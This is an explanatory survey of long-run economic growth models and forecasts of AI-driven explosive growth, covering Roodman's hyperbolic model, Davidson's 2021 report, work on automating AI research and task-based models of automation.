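In a simple version of the argument, land is fixed and output is Y = A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1. If income per person always returns to a subsistence level m, then Y = mP, and so P^(1−α) = A/m. Population can therefore grow only when technology does. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to P. Population's percentage growth rate is then also proportional to P, which gives the hyperbolic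 equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start, which is a better test than fitting a curve to dates because it checks the mechanism directly. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. His theory also explains why the 1960 forecast failed. Once people used extra income to live better instead of having more children, the second step stopped working. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about the economy in *1960* (2019), arguing that the predicted explosion was cancelled when population growth slowed.

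Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. In Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted two million years of estimated world output with combinations of exponential terms. The simplest is a sum,

y = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t) + …

Each term grows at its own constant rate, so a fast-growing term that starts tiny eventually overtakes a slow-growing term that starts large. Hanson calls the three main modes hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

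Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. The economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so a hundredfold speed-up would mean doubling about every ten weeks. The evidence is weak because three modes give only two transitions from which to guess the size and timing of a third.

If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should rise continuously, so the lack of any rise over the past half century counts against the theory. If growth instead comes in modes, steady growth is normal between transitions and provides little information about when the next one will come. Hanson's equation also never reaches infinity unless ever-faster modes keep arriving.

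### Roodman's record of world output

Roodman switched from population to output because he considers output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His paper, dated June 2020, appeared on a public preprint server in May 2026 with its data still ending in 2019. His preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE, with an estimated world population of 4 million. At $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 dollars, gross world product was $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, or $9,663 for each of 7.6 billion people.

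Growth rates calculated from his series show the acceleration clearly:

- 10,000 to 5000 BCE: 0.005 percent a year
- 1 to 1000 CE: 0.04 percent
- 1500 to 1820: 0.3 percent
- 1820 to 1870: 0.8 percent
- 1870 to 1913: 2.1 percent
- 1950 to 1970: 4.9 percent
- 1970 to 2019: 3.5 percent

The ancient figures are rough because historians have some evidence on early populations, including Roman and Chinese censuses, but almost none on incomes. For dates before 1500 without an income estimate, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. This gives the wrong result for the fourteenth century. His series has world income per person falling from $551 to $541, although the plague that killed much of Europe's population probably made the survivors richer.

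To allow for this, he borrows rough error margins from a historical database used in climate research: plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BCE, 75 percent in 1 CE, 25 percent in 1700 and 1 percent since 2000. The oldest observations count about a third as much as modern ones in his estimates. Since people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, the early output figures are mostly population estimates expressed in dollars.

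### Adding chance to the equation

A smooth curve leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman therefore added randomness to the hyperbolic equation, using mathematics that financial economists developed to price options. Over each short interval, GWP changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic part, in which society invests some of its output in the people, tools and ideas that produce more output. The second is steady decay, such as people forgetting knowledge, which is why δ is normally negative. The third is random shocks, dW, whose size depends on σ and on how large the economy is.

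In this model, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so a plague also slows later growth, and early good luck speeds it up. When Roodman ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE, one of twenty simulated histories took off by 3000 BCE, and others still had not taken off by 5000 CE.

He then found the values of the four parameters that make the record most probable, treating each observation as a step from the one before. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the size of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, and an economy that becomes ten times as large grows 3.5 times as fast. The decay term is indistinguishable from zero.

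Roodman's estimation method seems sound. When he used it to recover B from simulated histories whose true B was 0.552, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method Kremer had used. In his model, starting from the level of output in 2019, the chance that GWP never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output only one possibility among many.

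The median explosion year of 2047 has a standard error of 8 years, which reflects uncertainty about the equation's parameters. Chance adds further spread, because a run of bad luck would delay the explosion even if every parameter were exactly right. With the parameters held at his estimates, Roodman's formula puts the middle 90 percent of explosion dates between about 2039 and 2059. The model has no finite median for GWP in 2047 because half of the simulated paths have exploded by then. By 2100, practically all of them have.

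### How much the date moves

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. They differ in whether they include rough estimates from before 10,000 BCE and in whether they use every year since 1950 or only one year in ten.

| Data | Scale effect B | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year since 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| From 1 million BCE, one year in ten since 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
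| From 10,000 BCE, every year since 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, one year in ten since 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

Roodman says he only "mildly" prefers the last version. He leaves out the oldest data because language changed how ideas spread, and he thins the modern data because booms and recessions tend to reverse themselves, which can make the economy look less prone to accelerate than it is. Both arguments are reasonable, but the thinning alone brings the date forward by 19 to 26 years. The million-year version also implies, strangely, that humanity had a 98 percent chance of never taking off, starting from 1 million BCE.

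Errors in the ancient data have less effect. Roodman lowered every GWP figure by its margin of uncertainty, which cut the oldest to about a third of their value and barely changed recent ones, and the median year moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising every figure by its margin moved it to 2043. Each check shifts all the figures in one direction, so neither shows how much the median would move if the figures were too high in one century and too low in another.

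Roodman also tested the model on a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long that ends in 2000. For comparison, he cut off his own series at the same date. The median predicted explosion year was 2031 with his data and 2022, which has already passed, with De Long's. The 2031 figure casts more doubt on the model, because adding 19 years of data to the same series delayed the predicted explosion by 16 years.

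This happens because, with fixed parameters, the expected wait is proportional to Y^(−B), so it shortens only as output grows. Growth of 3 percent in a year cuts a 28-year wait by about 1.6 percent, or less than half a year. Each year of ordinary growth therefore makes the predicted date of the explosion about six months later. Output grew by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2026, which would put the median at about 2051 if B is not re-estimated.

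### Growth since 1950 against the model

By the growth rate formula 1/(BT), where T is the number of years left, a smooth curve that ends in 2047 with B equal to 0.55 implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent, in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026, with 21 years left. Actual growth was 2.9 percent in 2019 on Roodman's series, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 on a comparable basis, at purchasing power parity.

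The gap in levels is already large. On the smooth curve, GWP in 2026 would be 69 percent higher than in 2019. In 2037 it reaches about $500 trillion in Roodman's 1990 dollars, nearly seven times the 2019 level. That is roughly $700 trillion in the 2025 dollars of the earlier growth table, compared with about $170 trillion if growth were 3 percent a year. The curve passes the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth in 2041.

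This arithmetic leaves out the model's decay term and random shocks. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation implies average growth of about 7 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With that much noise, a few slow years are not strong evidence against the model. A rough calculation suggests that about one simulated path in seven would have grown as little as the world did between 2019 and 2026.

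But the shocks in the fitted equation may be too large. Annual growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent since 1950, far steadier than the equation implies. To keep the equation solvable, he had to use the same B for the shocks as for growth, and he acknowledges that the model may misestimate how random history is as a result. If the shocks are too large, the model makes ordinary growth look less surprising than it should.

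The next table covers a longer period to avoid relying on a handful of years. For each decade, it compares the growth rate the fitted equation implies for GWP at the start of the decade with the growth that followed.

| Period | Growth implied at the start | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
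| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The implied growth rate rises every decade because the economy keeps getting bigger. The actual rate started far above it, fell below it in the 1980s and was 2.4 percentage points below it in the 2010s. Postwar growth was unusually fast, partly because Europe and Japan were recovering and catching up, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to trend. That would explain a fall from 5 percent, but not why growth did not rise again in the decades that followed.

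Roodman reports the same problem using formal tests. If the model were right, actual outcomes would be spread evenly across its predicted ranges, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, the outcomes for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall high in those ranges, each higher than the last, and those since 1960 fall steadily lower. With annual data after 1950, the model fails the tests for both evenness and independence. With the thinned data, it fails only the independence test, and Roodman suspects that it passes the evenness test only because so few observations remain.

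Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each outcome from earlier data alone. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predicted range. The next two data points are also above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was therefore a larger break than the model can easily explain, which favours Hanson's modes over a single smooth process. Roodman's statistical test clearly rejects a single, constant process of exponential growth over the whole period, but hardly anyone believes in that, and he did not test his model against a sequence of modes.

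The same method applied to population alone gives a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Von Foerster used a similar equation and got 2026. Six decades of falling fertility moved the date back by a century and a half, and a few more decades of steady economic growth could also push back the date forecast for output.

### Why standard growth theory allows explosions

Roodman supports his forecast with economic theory as well as curve-fitting. He argues that the hyperbolic equation is a special case of models economists commonly use, with one assumption changed. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, people invest part of output in machines and buildings, while technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Those fixed rates keep growth steady. The OECD projection treats technical progress the same way.

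Roodman's alternative lets output feed back into every input, including technology. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then add 4 units to each input in the next generation. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36, which is a ninefold increase after a fourfold increase in the first generation.

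One objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find, since each improvement in computer chips takes far more research than it used to. In Roodman's model this slows the acceleration but does not necessarily prevent it, because a richer economy can also fund more research. One parameter is positive if discoveries make further discoveries easier and negative if they make them harder. In his example economy, stagnation is unstable unless this parameter is below −9, and he calculates a value of about −3 from US data since 1930.

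In this model, if all inputs respond to output, the economy generally either explodes or decays, and it grows steadily only if the parameters balance almost exactly. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth, since standard models produce constant growth only by assuming it.

The argument depends on higher output leading to more workers as well as more ideas. The example economy assumes this, with output adding workers just as it adds machines. That was a fair description of the world before about 1800, but falling fertility has made it a poor one since. If the workforce doesn't grow with output, the case for a growth explosion depends on whether research and machines alone can keep growth accelerating.

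### What an infinite forecast can mean

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047, so he looks for factors missing from the equation that would start to matter before then. For example, the equation treats innovation as continuous and spreading worldwide instantly, while real inventions take years to spread. Including these delays would remove the infinity, but GWP could still become extremely large.

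The model also omits changes in people's behaviour. It fixes the share of output that goes into each kind of investment, which may be reasonable when growth is steady but is much less so when the economy doubles every few years.

The third is the natural world. Roodman gave a simulated economy a stock of resources that renews slowly and shrinks as production rises. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then growth used them up, and output collapsed to almost nothing. The example shows that an economy can accelerate for millennia without heading for infinity, so the forecast of infinite output is not a reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

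He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. If the long-run pattern holds, he expects some kind of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks the same instability could also lead to a crash caused by environmental damage, a pandemic or AI itself. He presents the model as an "outside view", a base rate from long history to set against the detailed case for slowing growth, and he thinks both deserve some weight.

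The model is hard to use as a forecast of GWP in any particular year, because its literal output is impossible and the looser reading covers both enormous growth and collapse. It does support giving some probability to growth rates outside the range of the past century.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Some recent research suggests that productivity growth slows over time instead of accelerating. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by a fixed amount each year, across countries and periods. Economists normally assume that it rises by a percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 1 each year, it reaches 175 after 75 years, and its annual growth rate falls from 1 percent to under 0.6 percent.

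Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same result with a statistical method that initially favoured the usual assumption, and found that professional forecasters' predictions also fit the additive pattern. If they are right, the scale effect on productivity has been negative over recent decades, whereas a hyperbolic model requires a positive one.

The evidence for additive growth conflicts less with Roodman's over the very long run. Philippon finds that the annual increment grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Growth that is additive for a century at a time, with occasional jumps to larger increments, would still look like acceleration over thousands of years. But this pattern doesn't show when the next jump will come, and it gives no reason to expect one by 2047.

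Tom Davidson, who commented on Roodman's drafts and wrote a program that lets others rerun the model, discusses the long record in his 2021 report on AI and economic growth. He takes it as a reason to consider explosive growth possible this century, but he puts less trust in the model's date because growth has been slower than the model predicts. He thinks it matters more whether AI could let the economy turn output into more workers and researchers again.

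## Davidson's case that AI could bring growth above 30 percent a year

Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that, by 2100, someone would develop AI able to make gross world product grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Her estimate would have to be far too high if economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent for the rest of the century. Davidson looked for such reasons and did not find them.

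### Machines in place of people

Davidson's argument depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. For most of history, capital, workers and ideas were all accumulable, as they are in Roodman's model.

More output led to more inputs, which led to more output. This loop sped up over time because any number of people can use the same idea, so doubling every input, including technology, more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns.

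From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more people. Davidson thinks this change, the demographic transition, ended the acceleration of growth.

Investment in machines alone could not keep the loop going, as in the OECD's model, because machines need people to work with them.

AI could remove this limit. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that do every task a human worker can do, at lower cost. A firm that wants more workers could then build robots, so the labour supply would again grow with output. More robots would also do more research, so ideas would grow faster.

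### The condition for accelerating growth

One of the models in the report, adapted from work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, makes the argument exact. In a simplified form, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^γ × W^(1−α−γ)

where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and W is land and natural resources, whose supply is fixed. The exponents show how much each input matters. Research has a similar equation, and the amount of new technology each year is

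A^φ × K^β × L^λ × W^(1−β−λ)

Here φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. The lower it is, the harder ideas become to find. If people's numbers don't respond to output, growth keeps accelerating when

β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

The left side measures how strongly growth feeds back into research through capital. The right side measures how quickly research gets harder.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from American data that φ is about −2, which makes the right side 3. At that value, each time technology doubles, research needs eight times (2³) as much input to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

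Suppose first that production and research both need human workers, and that capital has an exponent of 0.4 in each, about its present share of income. When technology doubles, output and capital both rise about 3.2-fold once investment has caught up. That raises research input by a factor of only 3.2^0.4, or 1.6, but it needs to rise eightfold. The ratio in the formula is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, well below 3, so growth can continue only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

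If machines do all the work, capital takes over labour's share and its exponent rises to 0.9, while land and resources keep the remaining 0.1. Doubling technology then raises output and capital 1,024-fold in the long run and research input 512-fold, far more than the eightfold increase required. The formula gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, which exceeds 3, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

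The result depends heavily on the share of production and research that land and resources account for. If that share were a quarter, the formula would give 0.75/0.25, exactly 3, and growth would not accelerate. Automation would have to raise capital's share from about 40 percent to more than 75 percent for growth to accelerate in this model. Capital's share rose by about 5 percent in the 20 years before the report, and at that pace it would not pass 75 percent this century.

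Meeting the condition makes the growth rate rise but does not determine when it will reach 30 percent. In the models Davidson studied, this could take a few decades after robots arrive, because the economy must first build enough of them. He thinks the actual delay would more likely be years rather than decades.

### Competing accounts of growth

Davidson weighs two ways of extrapolating past growth. The "standard story" extends the 2 percent annual growth in income per person that the richest countries have had for about 150 years. The "explosive growth story" extends the acceleration of growth over the past ten thousand years, as David Roodman's model does. Davidson also takes seriously an "ignorance story", in which economists understand neither trend well enough to rule out another rise in growth.

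To choose between them, he asks why growth has been so steady since 1900. Many theories can explain this only if one number has exactly the right value. In a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel, for example, productivity per worker has to rise in exact proportion to capital per worker. If it rises slightly faster, output becomes infinite, and if it rises slightly more slowly, growth fades to zero. The economist Robert Solow thought this kind of luck so unlikely that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect it.

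Pietro Peretto tried to avoid this problem in a 2020 model where new firms appear at just the rate needed to spread research spending thinly and keep growth steady. Davidson admires the attempt but doubts the result, partly because the model implies that banning new firms would lead to infinite output.

He puts about 75 percent probability on the view that population growth explains the steady growth. In the "semi-endogenous" models that take this view, ideas get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, so the models imply slower economic growth this century. He cites one such projection in which output per person grows by only 0.45 percent a year until 2100.

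The same models imply explosive growth if machines can replace the missing researchers and workers, so Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible, and his forecast depends heavily on AI.

The evidence that larger populations produced faster progress is suggestive but thin. Michael Kremer compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their technology levels ranked in the same order as their original populations. Five cases are too few to settle the question, and Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Many economic historians instead explain modern growth by a single change around the industrial revolution. Davidson accepts that this is possible, but argues that anyone who believes in such a jump needs a reason to rule out another one in the future.

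He also adjusted Roodman's model, which implied growth of about 7 percent in 2020, to start from the actual recent rate of about 3.5 percent. Over the long run, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent with each doubling of GWP. If that continued, growth would rise from 3.5 percent to 4.9, 6.9, 9.6 and so on, and would pass 30 percent after seven doublings, or about 65 years.

The actual model draws changes in growth at random from the historical record, giving more weight to recent periods. It gives a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50 percent chance by 2093, and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. Davidson doesn't take the precise numbers seriously. Like Roodman's model, it does not account for AI, so it cannot forecast when machines will be able to replace workers.

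### What the AI would have to do

Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks, including making goods and services, doing research and putting new technologies to use. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, his summary of the report, lists cutting-edge science, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories among the jobs AI would have to take over.

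Davidson thinks AI could bring growth above 30 percent a year without replacing people perfectly at everything. But automating a few tasks would give only a temporary boost, so the economy would need to keep automating a large share of the remaining ones.

Davidson uses a "virtual worker" as a rough threshold: AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. Such AI couldn't do physical work by itself, but he believes it would probably develop the necessary robots quickly. His report includes no argument for this step, although much of the economy is physical work.

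### The probabilities

The main text gives more than a 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century. It multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI would cause explosive growth. These are lower bounds. In an appendix, Davidson gives his best guesses:

- There is a 45 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080, a cut-off that leaves 20 years for growth to speed up.
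- If it arrives, there is an 80 percent chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth.
- There is a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent this.

The probabilities of the last two steps multiply to 60 percent, and those of all three to 27 percent. Davidson adds a small chance of explosive growth from other causes, such as computer emulations of human brains, and rounds the total to 30 percent. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes this 30 percent as conditional on advanced AI, but the conditional figure is 60 percent.

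The appendix also sets a stricter test than the main text, with output per person growing by more than 30 percent a year for over ten years. The full set of outcomes is:

| Growth in world output per person, to 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30 percent a year for more than 10 years | about 30% |
| Above 5 percent for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5 and 5 percent on average | about 25% |
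| Below 1.5 percent on average | about 40% |

The figures add up to more than 100 percent because he rounded them. He says that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60 percent. In a reply to a reader of his summary, he added that the probabilities assume civilisation does not collapse.

The 45 percent is the least certain of the three numbers. It combines Cotra's forecast based on the cost of computing power (about 50 percent by 2080), a survey of AI researchers (about 45 percent) and Davidson's own estimate from historical analogies (about 15 percent). Almost any change in expectations about AI since 2021 would change this number and therefore the total. If Davidson had been certain that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080, his method would have given a total of 60 percent.

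### Why computers and electricity did not do it

Electricity and computers did not permanently raise growth in the richest countries, and sceptics expect the same of AI. Davidson replies that these technologies automated only part of the work. When machines made farming far more productive, people soon had enough food and spent their extra income on other things. Farming shrank as a share of the economy, and growth came to depend on the work machines could not yet do.

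If AI only continues that pattern, he expects no acceleration. If it automates everything, no slow sector is left to hold growth back. Economists have since debated the intermediate case, where a few essential tasks are hard to automate.

Davidson concedes that steady growth in the richest countries is stronger evidence against explosive growth than the slowdown in world growth since the 1960s. World growth includes poor countries catching up, while growth in the richest countries has accelerated little for about 120 years. He thinks falling fertility can explain this, but someone who doubts that explanation should be more sceptical of explosive growth.

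The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014, such as faster productivity growth or a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests counted against it, and the other two suggested it would come around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not much of a reason to doubt it later in the century.

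### Ideas that get harder to find

Keeping technology growing at a constant rate has required an exponentially rising number of researchers. The condition for accelerating growth already accounts for this through φ, and with Bloom's estimate of φ, the condition is still met if machines replace workers.

Falling returns to research could also explain why growth stopped accelerating, in which case replacing workers with AI might not make it accelerate again. Davidson tested this by varying φ in several models. Across values from 0.5, which fits the very long run, down to about −2, growth accelerated whenever extra output produced extra workers and was steady when population grew independently of output.

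Davidson's case is weaker if AI automates research but production still needs people. Output then grows only as fast as technology, and growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. Bloom's estimate of φ for the whole economy is not above zero. Davidson replies that automated researchers would work on automating production too. He also cites estimates of φ of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, the areas where progress matters most for building more AI.

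Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of research on AI and growth. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

### Whether any theory predicts such growth

Davidson argues that standard growth theories predict growth of 30 percent a year if one assumption changes so that capital can do the work of people. This is his answer to sceptics who might say that no established theory predicts such growth. With that change, even a model in which technology improves at a fixed rate predicts rising growth, because investment expands the workforce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes the same argument for AI that can replace people in most or all tasks.

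Some theories don't predict explosive growth. In Frankel's model, adding workers doesn't raise output, so adding robot workers would not either. The theories that do predict an explosion have never been tested in an economy where machines could replace people. Davidson allows for this by assigning a probability of 80 percent, rather than something higher, to the tendency toward explosive growth.

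Davidson gives little weight to the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside anything seen before. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. People in 5000 BCE or in 1400 would have been wrong to rule out a further tenfold rise. This shows that past growth rates are a poor upper limit, but not that another tenfold rise is coming, least of all within 80 years.

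In the survey by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, no expert's 90th percentile for average growth in output per person exceeded 6 percent a year. Davidson calls this the most compelling evidence for the standard story, but he notes that the survey did not ask about outcomes the experts considered less than 10 percent likely and did not prompt them to think about AI.

### What his analysis implies for GWP in 2100

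The report does not give GWP levels for each starting date, but its definitions allow a rough calculation. The table starts from a GWP of $120 trillion in 2025, at market exchange rates and in 2025 dollars. GWP then grows by 2 percent a year, except during the explosive period, when it grows by exactly 30 percent a year.

| Explosive growth begins | GWP in 2047 | GWP in 2100 if it lasts 10 years | GWP in 2100 if it lasts 20 years | GWP in 2100 if it never stops |
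|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | $1,000 trillion | $6,000 trillion | $68,000 trillion | $1.1 billion trillion |
| 2060 | $186 trillion | $6,000 trillion | $68,000 trillion | $8.7 million trillion |
| Never | $186 trillion | $530 trillion | $530 trillion | $530 trillion |

Ten years of fast growth is the shortest period that would pass the test in his appendix, and it multiplies GWP in 2100 by about 11. GWP in 2100 is the same whether those ten years begin in 2040 or 2060, because both paths have ten fast years and 65 slow ones. The starting date matters a great deal for GWP in 2047, but it matters for 2100 only if the fast growth is still going on then, in which case starting 20 years earlier makes GWP that year 128 times as large.

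The actual totals would be higher, whatever year 30 percent growth began, because growth would first pass through 5, 10 and 20 percent. The 2 percent path is also just one version of a future without explosive growth. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson puts at least a 25 percent chance on a world economy that doubles only about every 50 years by 2100. That is about 1.4 percent growth a year, close to the OECD's baseline, which reaches roughly $410 trillion.

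His median forecast is therefore quite ordinary, with GWP per person growing 1.5 to 5 percent a year. At the bottom of that range, GWP would reach about $460 trillion in 2100 if population grows by a quarter. He also gives a 30 percent chance of explosive growth, which would raise GWP to at least several thousand trillion dollars. There is no clear upper limit because the report does not forecast when such growth would stop.

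### Automating AI research

Five years later, Davidson returned to the question with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI that first automates AI research. Their plain-language article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

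The model is semi-endogenous, the type Davidson favoured in 2021, but it divides the economy into linked sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

Davidson and colleagues find that two feedback loops work against diminishing returns: a technological one between research sectors, and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

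A made-up example shows why the links matter. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research AI can do, but each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the one before. Software progress then slows down. If better software also leads to better chips, which let AI do another 50 percent more research, each doubling triples the research AI can do. That is more than the 2.5 times needed, so progress speeds up, although neither effect would have been enough alone.

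In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough.

This condition is much weaker than the one in the 2021 report, which required AI that could automate a very wide range of work throughout the economy. Here nearly all the automation is in software research, so the result depends more on how strongly progress in one sector helps the others. Economists have little evidence for measuring those links when machines do the research. As with Roodman's model, no economy can follow the path to infinity, so six years is better read as a sign of how quickly the feedback loops could build up than as a forecast date for GWP.

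Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop alone is enough to sustain accelerating AI progress at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two sources are not independent. The estimates concern progress in AI, which could speed up for some time before it has much effect on GWP.

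Most such models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time and then combine the results.

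In the earlier example, doubling technology gave research 512 times as much input when it needed only eight times as much. That leaves plenty of room for waste, but the margin eventually disappears if each additional researcher adds less as their numbers grow. In its study, Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably later.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. It forecasts that they will automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. The stage at which the 2026 model begins would then arrive sooner. Davidson's 45 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080 would also look low, although his virtual worker has to do more than research, which itself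 involves more than writing code.

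## Economic models of AI automation and the growth they predict

Davidson's case depends on machines being able to do almost all human work. Many economists who model AI ask the narrower question of how much of the work AI will take over and what happens to output while people still do the rest. Their estimates range from 1 or 2 percent of extra output after ten years to growth of about 18 percent a year. Their equations are closely related, and the estimates differ mostly because of how much work each model assigns to AI.

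### An economy made of tasks

Task-based models treat production as a set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, driving a van or drawing a patient's blood. People do each task until technology lets machines do it, and then firms use whichever of the two is cheaper. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide from the maker of the Claude AI models, uses the example of a nurse. AI might record her patients' vital signs and order the ward's supplies, but it can't bathe a patient, so she keeps her job and spends her time differently.

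In a simple version, machines do a share Φ of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is

Y = [Φ × m^r + (1 − Φ) × h^r]^(1/r),  where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here m is the amount of each machine task, h is the amount of each human task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is infinite, any task can replace any other. If σ is close to zero, the economy needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, so more of one task adds little output without more of the others.

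Suppose machines do half the tasks and the amount of every task starts at 1, so output is also 1. Machines then improve until they do ten times as much. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

Output rises by about 80 percent, although half the economy has become ten times as productive. Even unlimited machine output would only double the total, because the human half of the sum stays at 0.5. Other values of σ give very different results:

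| Elasticity σ | Output if machines do 10 times as much | Output if machines do an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, the tasks left to people limit total output, however cheap the automated tasks become. Progress in the automated tasks alone can raise output without limit if σ is 1 or more.

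Four models give widely different predictions. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) looks at cost savings on the tasks that AI can already do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, works out three scenarios for the United States. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies an economy where machines eventually do everything. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI automation in the world economy.

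| Model | Covers | Horizon | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 10 years | GDP 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher in total |
| Korinek and colleagues | United States | To the start of 2030 | Growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in the final year |
| Korinek and Suh | An imaginary economy | 20 years to full automation, then the long run | Growth of 18 percent a year after full automation |
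| *GATE* | World | The transition to advanced AI, with the timing set by the user | Depends on the user's assumptions |

### When AI saves a little on some tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. If AI cuts the cost of 5 percent of production by 20 percent, productivity rises by about 1 percent. The only inputs are the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each, and Acemoglu takes both from existing studies.

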